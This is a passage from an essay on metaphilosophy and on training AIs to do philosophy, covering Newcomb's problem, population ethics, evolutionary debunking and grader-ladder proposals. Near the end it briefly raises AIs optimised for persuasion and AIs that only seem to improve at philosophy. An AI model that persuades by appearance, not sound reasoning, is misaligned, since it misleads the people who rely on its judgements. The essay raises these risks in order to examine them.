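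Dai soon found a problem with this move. He imagined two people who each design an AI, knowing that the AIs will meet once and must choose whether to cooperate without seeing each other's code. He thought each designer would want their own AI to betray the other. The designers might then have to add an exception to the decision algorithm, which he disliked. Yudkowsky answered that they would not need one, because a timeless AI cooperates only if doing so makes the other AI sufficiently more likely to cooperate. Dai was not satisfied, because the AIs might still cooperate in just the cases where their designers would have preferred betrayal. After about a hundred comments, someone complained that the problem would not stay solved and said this was why people should formalise such things.

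The participants found this difficulty by trying a general idea on a new case. That is the best reason to keep working on particular questions, because a proposed method can seem faultless until someone finds a case it handles badly. But the participants only needed to agree that the case posed a problem, not to know the right answer in advance.

### The regress

The last stage of the path is the hardest because an argument that some method will work on new problems is itself a philosophical argument, and people can reject its premises as they do in any other philosophical debate. For example, some people who write about decision theory think any good theory must imply that two exact copies of an agent should cooperate. Others think that strong intuitions about particular cases are poor evidence, and that a theory should rest on general principles. To settle their dispute, they would have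 to agree on whether such intuitions count. That would require a view about how to assess kinds of evidence, and some would again appeal to cases and others to principles.

If someone must justify a method before anyone may use it, the demand for justification never ends, because each justification uses a method too. This regress affects object-level work as well as metaphilosophy. A moral philosopher who argues from imagined cases uses a method that other philosophers dispute, and so does one who argues from principles. The regress is therefore no reason to start with ethics instead of metaphilosophy. It does remove one reason to expect metaphilosophy to be easier, because people cannot end a disagreement simply by moving it up a level.

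Dai responded to Yudkowsky in 2009 by going up another level. He suggested asking why evolution gave people so much common sense about these problems, when that common sense seems to have given their ancestors little advantage. This could be productive because, unlike most moves to a higher level, it leads out of philosophy to a question about human origins on which biologists could find evidence.

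Another possible stopping point came up in the discussion of Deep Blue. A participant suggested looking for a decision algorithm that chooses itself when asked to choose among decision algorithms, since there might then be no further philosophy behind it. Some theories would fail this test. Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that agents following causal or evidential decision theory would, if they could, choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. But Dai answered that infinitely many algorithms would pass. One of them could use Solomonoff induction, even though it cannot account for anything uncomputable. People would still have to use their own judgement to choose among the algorithms that pass.

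### Can theories improve each other?

Jessica Taylor uses a comparison with compilers to suggest how people could start without a foundation. They could use an early theory of norms to improve their metaphilosophy, then use the improved metaphilosophy to develop a better theory of norms, just as programmers use each version of a compiler to build the next.

This means nobody has to finish one theory before starting on the other, but it does not guarantee that the theories will improve. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how someone could hide a flaw in a compiler so that it inserts the same flaw into every later version of itself. Programmers could read all of the new version's source code and find nothing wrong, because the flaw would exist only in the running compiler that translates it. A bad standard of argument could survive in philosophy in a similar way.

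Programmers can detect Thompson's trick by compiling the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the source code again. If the final program differs from the suspect compiler, something is wrong. Philosophers could similarly start from very different theories of norms or method and check whether they reach the same conclusions. This is much harder to arrange, because philosophers who disagree have often had the same training, and there may be no unrelated tradition that counts as doing the same task.

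A small model shows when circular support is harmless. Let *a* be the support for a theory of norms and *b* the support for a theory of method. Suppose that each theory gets some support from clear cases of its own, and also half as much as the other theory has:

*a* = 0.2 + ½*b*

*b* = 0.1 + ½*a*

The numbers are invented, but the equations have exactly one solution, *a* = 1/3 and *b* = 4/15. Each theory ends up with more support than it had alone, so the circularity is not a problem here. If each theory rested entirely on the other, the equations would be *a* = *b* and *b* = *a*. Any value shared by *a* and *b* would then be a solution, so the equations would not determine how much support either theory has.

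Taylor imagined a looser version of this, in which people judge how helpful they find one another and no one has final authority. She speculated that bargaining could turn their judgements into a common currency, but admitted that the idea confused her too. In the model at least, bootstrapping depends on some support from outside the circle. It can therefore work only as far as people have clear cases, proofs or observations that do not depend on the theories they are trying to improve.

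Object-level work can teach philosophers about method. In *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2024) asks how his metaphilosophy relates to the rest of his philosophy. He defends anti-exceptionalism, the view that philosophy's methods do not differ in kind from those of other sciences. He also thinks people assess sentences of the form "if A, then C" by supposing that A is true and judging C on that basis, a rule of thumb that usually works but sometimes leads to contradictions. If he is right, philosophers should be more careful about using their intuitions about such sentences as evidence. They would have learned this by studying the word "if", and could apply the lesson to arguments on other subjects.

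In the thread under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Connor Leahy argued that people learn best when they get quick feedback from reality, and that harder questions require more of it, just as physicists need particle accelerators to study the fundamentals of matter. Dai asked which philosophical questions Leahy expected to clarify by building a company. Leahy answered that acting in the world had taught him more than reading or thinking could have in the same time, about everything from practical decisions to his own values. This may well be true of him, but it does not favour moral philosophy over metaphilosophy, because people can do either for years at a desk without such feedback.

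### Harder, or only inseparable?

Of these arguments, only the comparison between doing and specifying gives much reason to think metaphilosophy is harder in itself. It applies to an explicit algorithm, less strongly to the kind of understanding Dai wants, and hardly at all to a modest tool that helps with a few problems. Yudkowsky is probably also right that a complete method is harder to find than one good answer, but a builder who faces hundreds of questions has to compare the difficulty of finding the method with the difficulty of answering them all.

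The other arguments show only that the two kinds of work depend on each other. People need some knowledge of a class of problems before they can trust a method for it, and they need new cases to find the method's faults. They also need at least a rough method before they can answer anything. This rules out leaving the object-level questions alone until the method is ready, but it doesn't require philosophers to settle ethics before anyone works on metaphilosophy.

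Dai later estimated, judging from comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades. If metaphilosophy takes about as long as metaethics, it is unlikely to be much of a shortcut to solving metaethics.

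## Three test cases: would a better method settle the question?

Even if we had a theory of metaphilosophy early, it would be a shortcut only if it settled the disputes people need settled. We can partly check this in advance, because rival camps in philosophy already share many rules of reasoning and usually disagree about only a few. A better method could show which side is right about a disputed rule, unless the rule can only be defended by assuming one side's answer. This test gives different results for Newcomb's problem, the comparison of populations of different sizes, and whether there are moral facts.

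### What the one-boxers' money proves

Both camps accept that one-boxers usually win more money. One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They argue that a theory of rational choice must be wrong if its followers can expect to end up poorer.

The philosopher David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, gave the two-boxers' usual answer, that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He concluded, with regret, that one-boxers need not accept this answer, or even the plausible claim that a good enough predictor could reward irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be.

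Lewis imagined that the predictor changes sides and promises the million only to people who will choose irrationally by the one-boxers' own standard. Suppose the irrational choice is to take one box. Taking one box is then excellent evidence that the million is there, which makes taking one box rational by that standard. The same contradiction arises if the irrational choice is to take both. If the two choices are equally good, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so the choices are not equally good. The predictor therefore cannot keep the promise. On the one-boxers' view, nobody can foresee that an irrational choice will pay better, because foreseeing it would make the choice rational. Lewis called this a standoff, in which one-boxers can consistently go on treating wealth as a sign of good reasoning and two-boxers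 can consistently go on denying that it is.

The dominance argument for two-boxing has a similar gap. Suppose someone argues that a bicycle owner shouldn't lock it because, whether or not a thief takes it, the owner is better off without the bother. Both camps reject this argument. Two-boxers say it fails because locking the bicycle helps to prevent the theft, and one-boxers say it fails because a theft is less likely given that the owner has locked it. Both explanations fit nearly every everyday case, because a choice that makes an outcome more likely usually helps to cause it. They lead to different answers only in cases like Newcomb's problem, where people already disagree.

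In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Ian Wells looks for a fairer test of success. He starts with a version in which an observer leaves the million for anyone with blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who always takes one box gets much richer than a green-eyed player who always takes both, but only because the first has better opportunities. Even evidential decision theorists would take both boxes here if they knew their own eye colour. Wells concludes that wealth is evidence of rationality only when players have had equal opportunities, which they do not have in Newcomb's problem.

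He then describes a game that does provide it. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for nothing or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has already forecast which the player will do, and controls a light. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected the player to take it for nothing, the light is on. If it holds the bill and the predictor expected the player to pay, the light is off. Otherwise the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. The player can look at the light at no cost, or pay a $2,000 fee to decide without looking. If the predictor is never wrong, evidential decision theory gives the options these values once the player has looked:

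| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take the box for nothing | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Evidential decision theorists who look will therefore pay for the box whatever they see, and lose $2,000 on average. Knowing this, they pay the fee to avoid looking, take the box for free, and lose $1,000 on average. Causal decision theorists look, take the box for free anyway, and gain $1,000 on average. Evidential decision theorists can no longer simply claim that their theory makes people rich.

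The test is not completely neutral, though. Wells defines players' circumstances by what their present choices can and cannot cause, so a one-boxer may object that Wells's idea of an equal opportunity already assumes the causal theory. *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, invites the same objection. The two-boxer decides that the sign of a rational person is the wealth they create, not the wealth they have, but creating wealth also means causing it.

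Someone who judges decision theories by how much money they make people could give up evidential decision theory and remain a one-boxer. A program of the kind Dai proposed in 2009 would take one box from Newcomb's predictor, and in Wells's game it would take the box without paying the fee, because its output has no connection with the first coin toss. One-boxers and two-boxers still disagree about whether a predictor rewarding people in advance for a way of choosing counts in its favour, and all the arguments on each side start from that side's own idea of success.

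### Grading philosophers by their answers

Dai cites the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers as evidence that they reason badly. That inference depends on already favouring one-boxing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a good method leads most philosophers to the right answer 80 per cent of the time, a bad one does so only half the time, and we initially give their method a 50 per cent chance of being good. We then learn that more of them favour two-boxing than one-boxing. If we were 95 per cent sure that one-boxing is right, our confidence in their method should fall to about 32 per cent. If we were 95 per cent sure that two-boxing is right, it should rise to about 61 per cent. If we thought both answers equally likely to be right, it should stay at 50 per cent.

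So Dai may be reasoning correctly from his own view of Newcomb's problem, but the survey should not persuade anyone who doesn't share that view. He also can't use the popularity of two-boxing to discredit the philosophers' method and then treat their discredited support for two-boxing as a further reason to take one box, because that would count his confidence in one-boxing twice.

Mistakes that both camps recognise are better evidence of bad reasoning. The order effect in the 2020 survey's trolley cases is an example, since nobody thinks that the order of two questions affects what is right. A researcher could look for similar mistakes in arguments about Newcomb's problem, such as a step that does not follow or a rule that its defenders drop when it becomes inconvenient. If one camp made many more of these mistakes, that would be a reason to trust it less, whichever answer is correct. It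 would still be weak evidence about whether to take one box or both, because a careless person can hold a correct view.

### Small steps to a repugnant conclusion

In population ethics, philosophers compare possible futures with different numbers of people. "Welfare" means how well a life goes for the person living it, and a life with positive welfare is worth living. A handout from Pomona College (2021) uses small numbers to show how a few harmless-looking steps lead to a conclusion most people don't want to accept.

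| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 100 people at 1.0 and 100 at 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| B | 200 people at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |

World A+ is world A with another 100 people whose lives are worth living. Their existence harms nobody, so A+ seems at least as good as A. World B has as many people as A+, with higher total and average wellbeing, shared equally, so B seems better than A+. It follows that B is better than A.

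We can repeat these steps. If each round doubles the population and reduces everyone's welfare to 0.8 times its previous level, ten rounds produce 102,400 people with welfare of about 0.11, and twenty produce about 105 million people with welfare of about 0.012. Each world is better than the one before, so the last is better than the first. This is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that however good the lives in a large population are, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) paraphrases Parfit's picture of such a life as working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

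Rival camps mostly agree on how to attack a theory here. They look for a case in which it ranks two populations absurdly, and they have found one for every simple theory. For example, *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) notes that if only average welfare matters, the first step fails because A+ has a lower average than A. But suppose that one person has a welfare of 100, and we must add either two people at +1 or one at −1. The average falls to 34 in the first case and 49.5 in the second, so on this theory we should add the person whose life is worse than nothing. Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion.

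He uses the same example against a compromise by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which multiplies average welfare by a number that grows more slowly with each additional person. With one setting of Ng's formula, the two options score about 92 and 94, and the one with the miserable life again scores higher. Another theory subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding the results. If the amount is 5, adding ten people at 4 counts as −10, while adding one person at −2 counts as −7.

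The philosopher Theodore Sider found a formula that avoids the repugnant conclusion and never counts adding a good life as a loss. It gives full weight to the best-off person and less to each person further down. With one choice of weights, it prefers a world with two people at 13.8 and 6 to a world with both at 10, although the second has more total welfare, equally distributed. Results like this are why Sider did not endorse the formula.

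### A proof that something must go

Philosophers might go on trying formulas for ever. Arrhenius used a proof to show that one kind of search is hopeless. In Arrhenius (2011), *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, the theorem concerns five conditions on any ranking of populations by how good they are. In plain words, they are:

1. If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
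2. Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for a slight loss to one person.
3. A slight loss to one well-off person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people almost to that person's level.
4. Some amount of misery is so bad that adding it is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many of them there are.
5. For some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good lives.

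The theorem is that no ranking satisfies all five conditions. The proof starts with a mixed population, in which many people have excellent lives and some are miserable. Suppose we replace the miserable people with a huge number whose lives are barely good. The fourth condition implies that this is no worse. We then lower the excellent lives while raising enough of the barely good ones, and the third condition implies that this is no worse either. The result is a huge crowd of people whose lives are all barely good, so that crowd is at least as good as the mixed population.

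But we can reach the opposite verdict from the same starting point. The second condition implies that we gain nothing by lifting the miserable people to barely good lives if enough others must give up excellent lives for barely good ones. The second and fifth conditions together imply that we also gain nothing by replacing the remaining excellent lives with a very large number of barely good ones. Everyone now has a barely good life, but each person is slightly better off than anyone in the crowd. By the first condition, this population is better than the crowd, so the mixed population must be better too, which contradicts the earlier verdict.

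Arrhenius concludes that people's considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, so at least one must be false. Accepting the repugnant conclusion does not solve the problem, because people who accept it can still find the fifth condition appealing. They may think that barely good lives can outweigh excellent ones, but not that enough of them can make up for any amount of terrible suffering. The theory that only total welfare matters violates this condition. Denying that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next does not help either. Arrhenius says that he can rebuild the theorems as claims about what people ought to choose, and that the result would be a situation in which every available act is wrong.

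The proof assumes that a finite number of slight losses can turn an excellent life into a terrible one. Some philosophers deny this and think that no number of barely good lives could equal an excellent one. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* grants that the original theorems do not apply to their view, then reworks the theorems for choices with uncertain results so that they do. Agreement on method can thus let people who disagree about the answer all accept the same proof, find the same hidden assumption, and repair it.

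### Which intuition should go?

The proof doesn't settle which of the conflicting beliefs to give up, so a theory of method would now have to. Rocché observes in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* that philosophers disagree even about what would count as a solution to the paradox that leads from A to B. Someone who trusts intuitions about cases may reject one of the steps because the conclusion is absurd, while someone who puts more trust in general principles may accept the conclusion because each step is so plausible.

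*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most explicit attempts to agree on a rule. It is a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Toby Ord and Yew-Kwang Ng. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agree that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive, and that the fact that many plausible principles lead to the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense. But they do not say whether the conclusion is true, or whether avoiding it would count in a theory's favour.

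The authors give several reasons for their shared position. Each accepts at least one, and some reject others. Some think the impossibility theorems are strong arguments for the repugnant conclusion. Others think the idea of a life barely worth living may be too unclear for the conclusion to mean anything definite, or that no population large enough to matter could ever exist. So the authors agree on a rule for judging theories, but not on why it holds or which theory it favours.

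The agreement is real but limited. People chose whether to sign, so the number of signatories doesn't show how common their view is. Under their rule, philosophers would also have more theories to choose from, because they would keep considering some that they might have dismissed. That may be good advice, but it would not help an AI that had to choose between a small, flourishing population and a vast one.

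One of their reasons could do more to settle the question. People's intuitions about the repugnant conclusion may be unreliable because people struggle to grasp very large numbers, are bad at adding up many small benefits, and may imagine themselves among the well-off or picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Psychologists could test the claim about numbers without taking a side in ethics, by measuring how badly people misjudge large totals in problems with a correct arithmetical answer.

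A clear result would still need interpreting, because it could count against the steps as well as the conclusion. The first round involves only 200 people, but in the twentieth the same step adds more than 50 million, and anyone who distrusts intuitions about large numbers should distrust that step too. Such a test could make some intuitions less persuasive, but people would still have to decide how much weight to give the rest.

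Late in his career, Parfit changed his mind about the rule. Zuber and colleagues report that he called his earlier reasoning about the repugnant conclusion a "mistake", because people cannot reject a strong argument merely by saying that its conclusion is implausible. This is a view about method, and it doesn't assume that the repugnant conclusion is true. But it gives little guidance with Arrhenius's theorem, where each way out means giving up something that looked plausible. To decide which argument is strong, people must again compare their confidence in the conditions.

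### Evidence for moral facts

In population ethics, people can doubt an intuition about large numbers and still trust their other moral beliefs. In metaethics, some philosophers cast doubt on all moral intuitions at once. They do this with debunking arguments, which try to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers they have taken a pill designed to make them believe it. The discovery takes away the person's reason for holding the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. It does not show the belief is false, and one species of baobab is native to Australia.

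The premises of the evolutionary version of the argument are that natural selection did a great deal to shape people's moral beliefs and that it does not track moral truth. Joyce argues that the capacity for moral judgement evolved because it helped people cooperate, so we can explain moral beliefs without supposing that any of them are true. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths helped anyone have more children, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the beliefs that evolution favoured were the true ones.

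Moral realists can accept both the pill example and the claim that evolution shaped morality. They disagree with debunkers about what a person may use as evidence. A debunker wants a reason to trust moral intuitions that doesn't itself rely on moral intuitions. A realist can reply that nobody meets this standard even for eyesight, because we had to use our eyes to find out that they are reliable. If that kind of reliance is acceptable, a realist might argue that pain is bad, that evolution led creatures to avoid pain, and that it therefore led people to at least one true moral belief. A debunker will answer that this is like checking the pill by asking the person who took it where baobabs grow.

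The comparison with eyesight helps the realist only up to a point. Eyesight could have failed many tests, for example by disagreeing with touch or a camera, and it generally passes them. Moral intuitions can conflict with one another, but realists and debunkers have no agreed instrument to check them against. Whether this lack matters depends partly on what kind of thing moral facts are.

If moral facts are facts about what helps people live well together, evolution could easily have pushed moral beliefs towards some of them, since cooperation also helped people survive. If they are facts outside the natural world that have no effect on anything, it's much harder to see how evolution could have done so. If they depend on people's own attitudes, as Street concludes, most of the problem disappears. Dale and Saad compare morality on this view to etiquette. A different history would have produced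 different table manners, but this doesn't debunk our beliefs about manners, because the facts about manners would have been different too.

People need at least a rough metaethical theory to judge how strong the debunking argument is, so they can't judge the argument first and then use the result to choose a theory. A realist who thinks moral facts are natural and one who thinks they are non-natural should worry about the argument to different degrees, even if they agree about every detail of human evolution.

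Debunkers can also reject a rule that many realists rely on. Under this rule, when an argument threatens a large part of what someone believes, a cautious person may conclude that one of its premises is false, since each premise is less certain than the beliefs the argument would overturn. Dale and Saad mention this as a possible reply to the sweeping arguments. Most people respond this way to proofs that motion is impossible, and there it seems right. But a debunker can say that the rule protects any large set of beliefs from criticism, including the beliefs of people who have all taken the same pill.

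If evolution undermines every belief about what people ought to do, it also undermines the rule on which the debunker's argument depends, that people ought to give up beliefs from unreliable sources. A debunker who confines the argument to morality must explain why beliefs about good evidence are safer from it. One possible reason is that ancestors who ignored evidence about predators died, while those who held false moral beliefs need not have suffered for it. This would support ordinary rules of evidence better than the unusual ones that philosophers need for questions such as whether insects matter.

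The same problem affects attempts to hand moral questions over to an AI. A developer who fears that evolution has distorted human values might tell the AI to follow whichever moral theory is true, without naming one. Dale and Saad point out that choosing this instruction rests on a judgement about values, which the most sweeping debunking argument would also undermine. The argument can cause trouble even if it is unsound. If a developer's evidence misleadingly suggests that human values are deeply mistaken, building those values into a powerful system anyway would seem wrong.

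More limited debunking arguments are easier to assess. Dale and Saad list attempts to discredit people's attachment to their own interests, their desire for retribution, and their preference for their own species. Each would leave people with other moral beliefs they could use to correct the mistake. Researchers could study where one of these attitudes comes from and whether it changes with details of a case that everyone considers irrelevant. But removing a belief doesn't supply a replacement. Someone who gave up the belief that humans matter more than other beings would still have to work out how much an AI matters compared with a human.

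### How far method gets

A better method would probably help most in population ethics, where proofs have already ruled out some combinations of beliefs and psychologists could test some of the reasons for doubting others. It would help least with moral realism, because people disagree about the rules of evidence partly because they disagree about what moral facts would be. Newcomb's problem falls in between. Both sides agree on almost everything except what it means for a choice to succeed.

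| Question | What both sides can accept | What they dispute | Can anyone defend the disputed rule without assuming an answer? | What method alone achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box or two? | The payoffs and the predictor's accuracy | Whether predictable wealth shows that a choice was rational | Not so far, because the proposed tests build in one side's idea of success | It removes some bad arguments and isolates the remaining disagreement |
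| Which population is better? | The proof that Arrhenius's five conditions conflict | How far to trust intuitions about extreme cases against general principles | Partly, by testing how well people judge large numbers | It rules out theories that try to satisfy all five conditions, but does not choose among the rest |
| Are there moral facts? | That beliefs lose their support if their source has no connection with the truth | Whether people may use moral beliefs to check whether moral beliefs are reliable | Probably not for morality as a whole, because the rule's force depends on what moral facts are | It may discredit particular intuitions, but leaves the main question open |

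## Training an AI to do philosophy without a theory of philosophy

David Lewis and Derek Parfit had no complete theory of how to do philosophy. They learned to do it by reading good work, writing their own and arguing with other people. An AI might learn in a similar way. Its builders would need a training procedure that works and some reason to believe that it has worked, but they would not need to solve metaphilosophy or answer the object-level questions. Such an AI could help where explicit rules of method do not settle a question, because a skilled philosopher can weigh arguments without a rule for how much each one counts.

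### Will whatever automates science also automate philosophy?

Companies are already building AIs to do science, and philosophy may be similar enough for the same techniques to work. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, makes this argument using Williamson's anti-exceptionalism. As the post summarizes him, Williamson counts philosophy as a science, though a non-natural one like mathematics, and thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. In his view, philosophers who study knowledge study knowledge itself, not the word "knowledge", just as ornithologists study birds. He also thinks philosophy advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some of them mediocre, rather than through a series of visionary leaps.

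If the methods overlap this much, an AI that can use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy. If progress comes in small steps, developers can also break a large question into pieces and have many copies of an AI work on them at once. The post's author isn't confident but thinks Dai's opposing view is more likely to be right, and wrote the argument down so that people would consider it.

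In a comment on the post, Dai repeated his point that philosophy has nothing like Solomonoff induction. He added that people make faster progress in mathematics and natural science than in philosophy, and have had more success in making AIs good at them. He attributed all this to a poorer understanding of what philosophy is, and asked how Williamson would explain it.

One possible explanation is that philosophy lacks the feedback available in mathematics and programming. Developers teach AIs to reason about those subjects by setting them many problems, marking the answers automatically, and adjusting the AI so that the reasoning behind correct answers becomes more likely. Nobody can write a program that marks answers in metaethics. An anti-exceptionalist can accept this, since a field could share its methods with physics and still lack easy ways to check its results. But the argument about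 AI then fails, because it requires both that philosophers work similarly to scientists and that the way developers train AIs for science also works for philosophy.

Dai had described the problem in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a post from January 2024. Image generators were then bad at hands, often drawing them with six fingers or two thumbs. Dai thought hands and philosophy were hard for AI for some of the same reasons, such as a shortage of good examples in the training data. But he thought philosophy lacked the remedies available for hands, where people could take more photographs, use their knowledge of anatomy, and see at a glance whether a picture was wrong. Image generators later became much better at hands, as Dai noted, which fits his diagnosis.

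A commenter asked why developers couldn't rely on existing philosophical writing and human grading. The commenter also expected people to notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and refuse to hand power to it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter thought the risk of an AI learning to write philosophy that only looks good was no more pressing than the risk of one recommending economic policies that only look good. Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy but will not know how to defend themselves against AIs optimised for persuasion. He has also worried that people would trust an AI that only seemed to improve at philosophy, whereas they don't trust today's AIs, which are obviously weak at it.

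Some judgements in science also have no answer key, such as which questions are worth asking and how much a result proves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a small test of this kind of judgement. AI agents worked on the topics of two machine-learning papers, and the papers' human authors reviewed the agents' work on a conference's six-point scale. The work on one topic got a 2 ("reject") and the work on the other got a 1 ("strong reject"). The reviewers complained of poorly motivated experiments, no new contribution, and prose that was hard to follow. In one case, the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

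Two papers are a very small sample, but the result suggests that Williamson could be right about philosophy even if AIs don't become good at it soon. The parts of science that depend on judgement may resemble philosophy closely, and AIs may be slow to learn both. If so, an AI's ability to prove hard theorems is weak evidence of how well it will do in ethics. An AI that reliably picks worthwhile research questions and draws sensible conclusions from messy evidence would be a better sign.

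### A ladder of graders

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In his August 2026 guest post for Forethought, he points out that people know many things they cannot check, such as that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with the appearance of age. He thinks philosophers also know some less obvious things, such as that logical positivism is false. Evolution selected people for having children, not for doing philosophy well, but they still developed some ability at it. Developers can aim for that ability directly, so he expects AIs to surpass humans eventually.

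He puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to find the correct answers to important questions in ethics. This is an estimate of what is possible, not of whether anyone will build such AIs or whether a particular plan would succeed, and he says he doesn't know when it would happen. He also says, without giving a number, that AIs which miss the right answers will probably still come closer to them than humans do. He thinks current models are worse at philosophy than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates.

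One of his plans uses today's philosophers to start a chain of graders:

1. Philosophers design tests for an AI and grade its reasoning, without marking it down for conclusions they merely disagree with.
2. Developers adjust the AI to earn better grades, until it is somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers.
3. The improved AI grades the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.
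4. Developers do this with several different AIs and trust the answers on which they converge.

Bentham's Bulldog sees two ways this could fail. Skill might not lead to one answer, because the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. The AIs would then become more impressive without agreeing. The graders might also reach a level where they can no longer recognise work better than their own, though he would be surprised if this ability suddenly stopped.

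The choice of the first graders could also cause trouble, because whoever grades the first AI will influence all the later ones. An analytic philosopher and an admirer of Jacques Derrida may each think that the other's best work is barely philosophy. Even fair-minded graders may penalise conclusions that strike them as bizarre, and one worry raised on an episode of Forethought's podcast is that selecting against "weird" moral conclusions could lock in something mediocre. For example, a panel of Jeremy Bentham's contemporaries would probably have given a low grade to the defence of decriminalising homosexuality that he wrote in the 1780s and never dared to publish.

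Small risks can also add up. If each generation of graders had a 5 per cent chance of introducing a lasting fault, a ladder of twenty generations would have a 36 per cent chance of avoiding one (0.95²⁰). This assumes that later graders never repair earlier faults. If they usually do, later generations could be safer than earlier ones, but that would depend on the first graders already being inside the basin of attraction.

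### Is good philosophy easier to recognise than to produce?

Every step of the ladder relies on graders who can recognise philosophy better than they could write themselves. As an example, Bentham's Bulldog says many people can see that Parfit's work is very good, though they could not have written it. In a LessWrong discussion about automating philosophy, one participant made the stronger claim that verifying an answer should be far easier than finding it in every field. Another gave chess as a counterexample, since checking that a move is the best one is no easier than finding it.

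To show that a chess move is best, you have to consider the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on, and also rule out every other move. No known chess position has more than 218 legal moves, so someone who could quickly tell whether a given move was best could find the best one by checking at most 218 moves. Checking therefore can't be much easier than finding. The participant suggested that philosophy might have the same structure, in which an argument is good if every objection to it has a reply that survives every further objection.

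The person who had made the general claim objected that if the only reason to think a move is best is that someone has tried all the others, nobody can learn much from it about other positions. They asked for an example of useful existing knowledge that wasn't far easier to check than to acquire.

Both were partly right, because some judgements about chess are easy to check. A beginner may not be able to find a forced checkmate in three moves but can follow it once someone points it out. Philosophy has similar cases. Gettier's counterexamples take up a few pages, and most readers see their force within minutes, although philosophers had apparently missed the problem for a very long time. Graders should therefore be fairly good at recognising a decisive objection. It is much harder to recognise that a theory has no undiscovered decisive objection, and an AI that acts on a moral theory relies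 on that judgement.

Chess players have another way to recognise superior skill. A club player may have no idea why AlphaZero made a particular move but can see that it keeps winning. Philosophers have no comparable record of wins, so they would have to judge a better philosopher argument by argument.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can grade arguments without agreeing on the conclusions. In one example, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of good. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that Bob has a point if Alice has said nothing about infinity, and that his objection is nearly irrelevant if she has explicitly limited her theory to finite cases.

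Four raters scored 52 critiques of 19 short texts from 0 to 1 without seeing one another's scores, and two others scored some of the critiques. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, having been told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, one about how to read the critique, one about how compelling an imagined case was, and one about whether the original text had already allowed for the point.

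This is good evidence for the first step of the ladder, although the raters had worked together on the project and others might have agreed less. It doesn't support the later steps, because the raters were not judging work beyond their own ability. Researchers could try those steps on a small scale by asking undergraduates to grade an AI's essays and training the AI on the grades. Professional philosophers who took no part in the training would then judge whether the essays had improved or only become more appealing to undergraduates.

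### Choosing the best reasoners where answers exist

The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, and Bentham's Bulldog calls it "arguably the most promising". Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different epistemic constitutions. One might give more weight than another to intuitions, to simplicity, or to judgements about particular cases over judgements about general principles. The AIs would then compete in fields where answers can be verified, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, so nobody would have to grade their philosophy. People would put their philosophical questions to the winners and trust the answers.

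The plan assumes that whatever makes an AI reason well about questions people can check will also make it reason well about questions they can't. This is very plausible for some habits. An AI that barely distinguishes ten thousand deaths from ten million will make poor forecasts about epidemics and be a poor guide to population ethics. The competition would expose this fault without anyone taking a position on ethics, and it could also expose overconfidence and carelessness.

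Other rules might never affect the competition. Suppose two AIs follow the same constitution except for one clause about ethics. When a firm intuition about a case conflicts with a simple principle, one AI keeps the intuition and the other gives it up. The clause makes no difference to a proof or a weather forecast, so the AIs tie in every contest. But they give opposite answers about the repugnant conclusion, and the people running the competition have no reason to prefer either.

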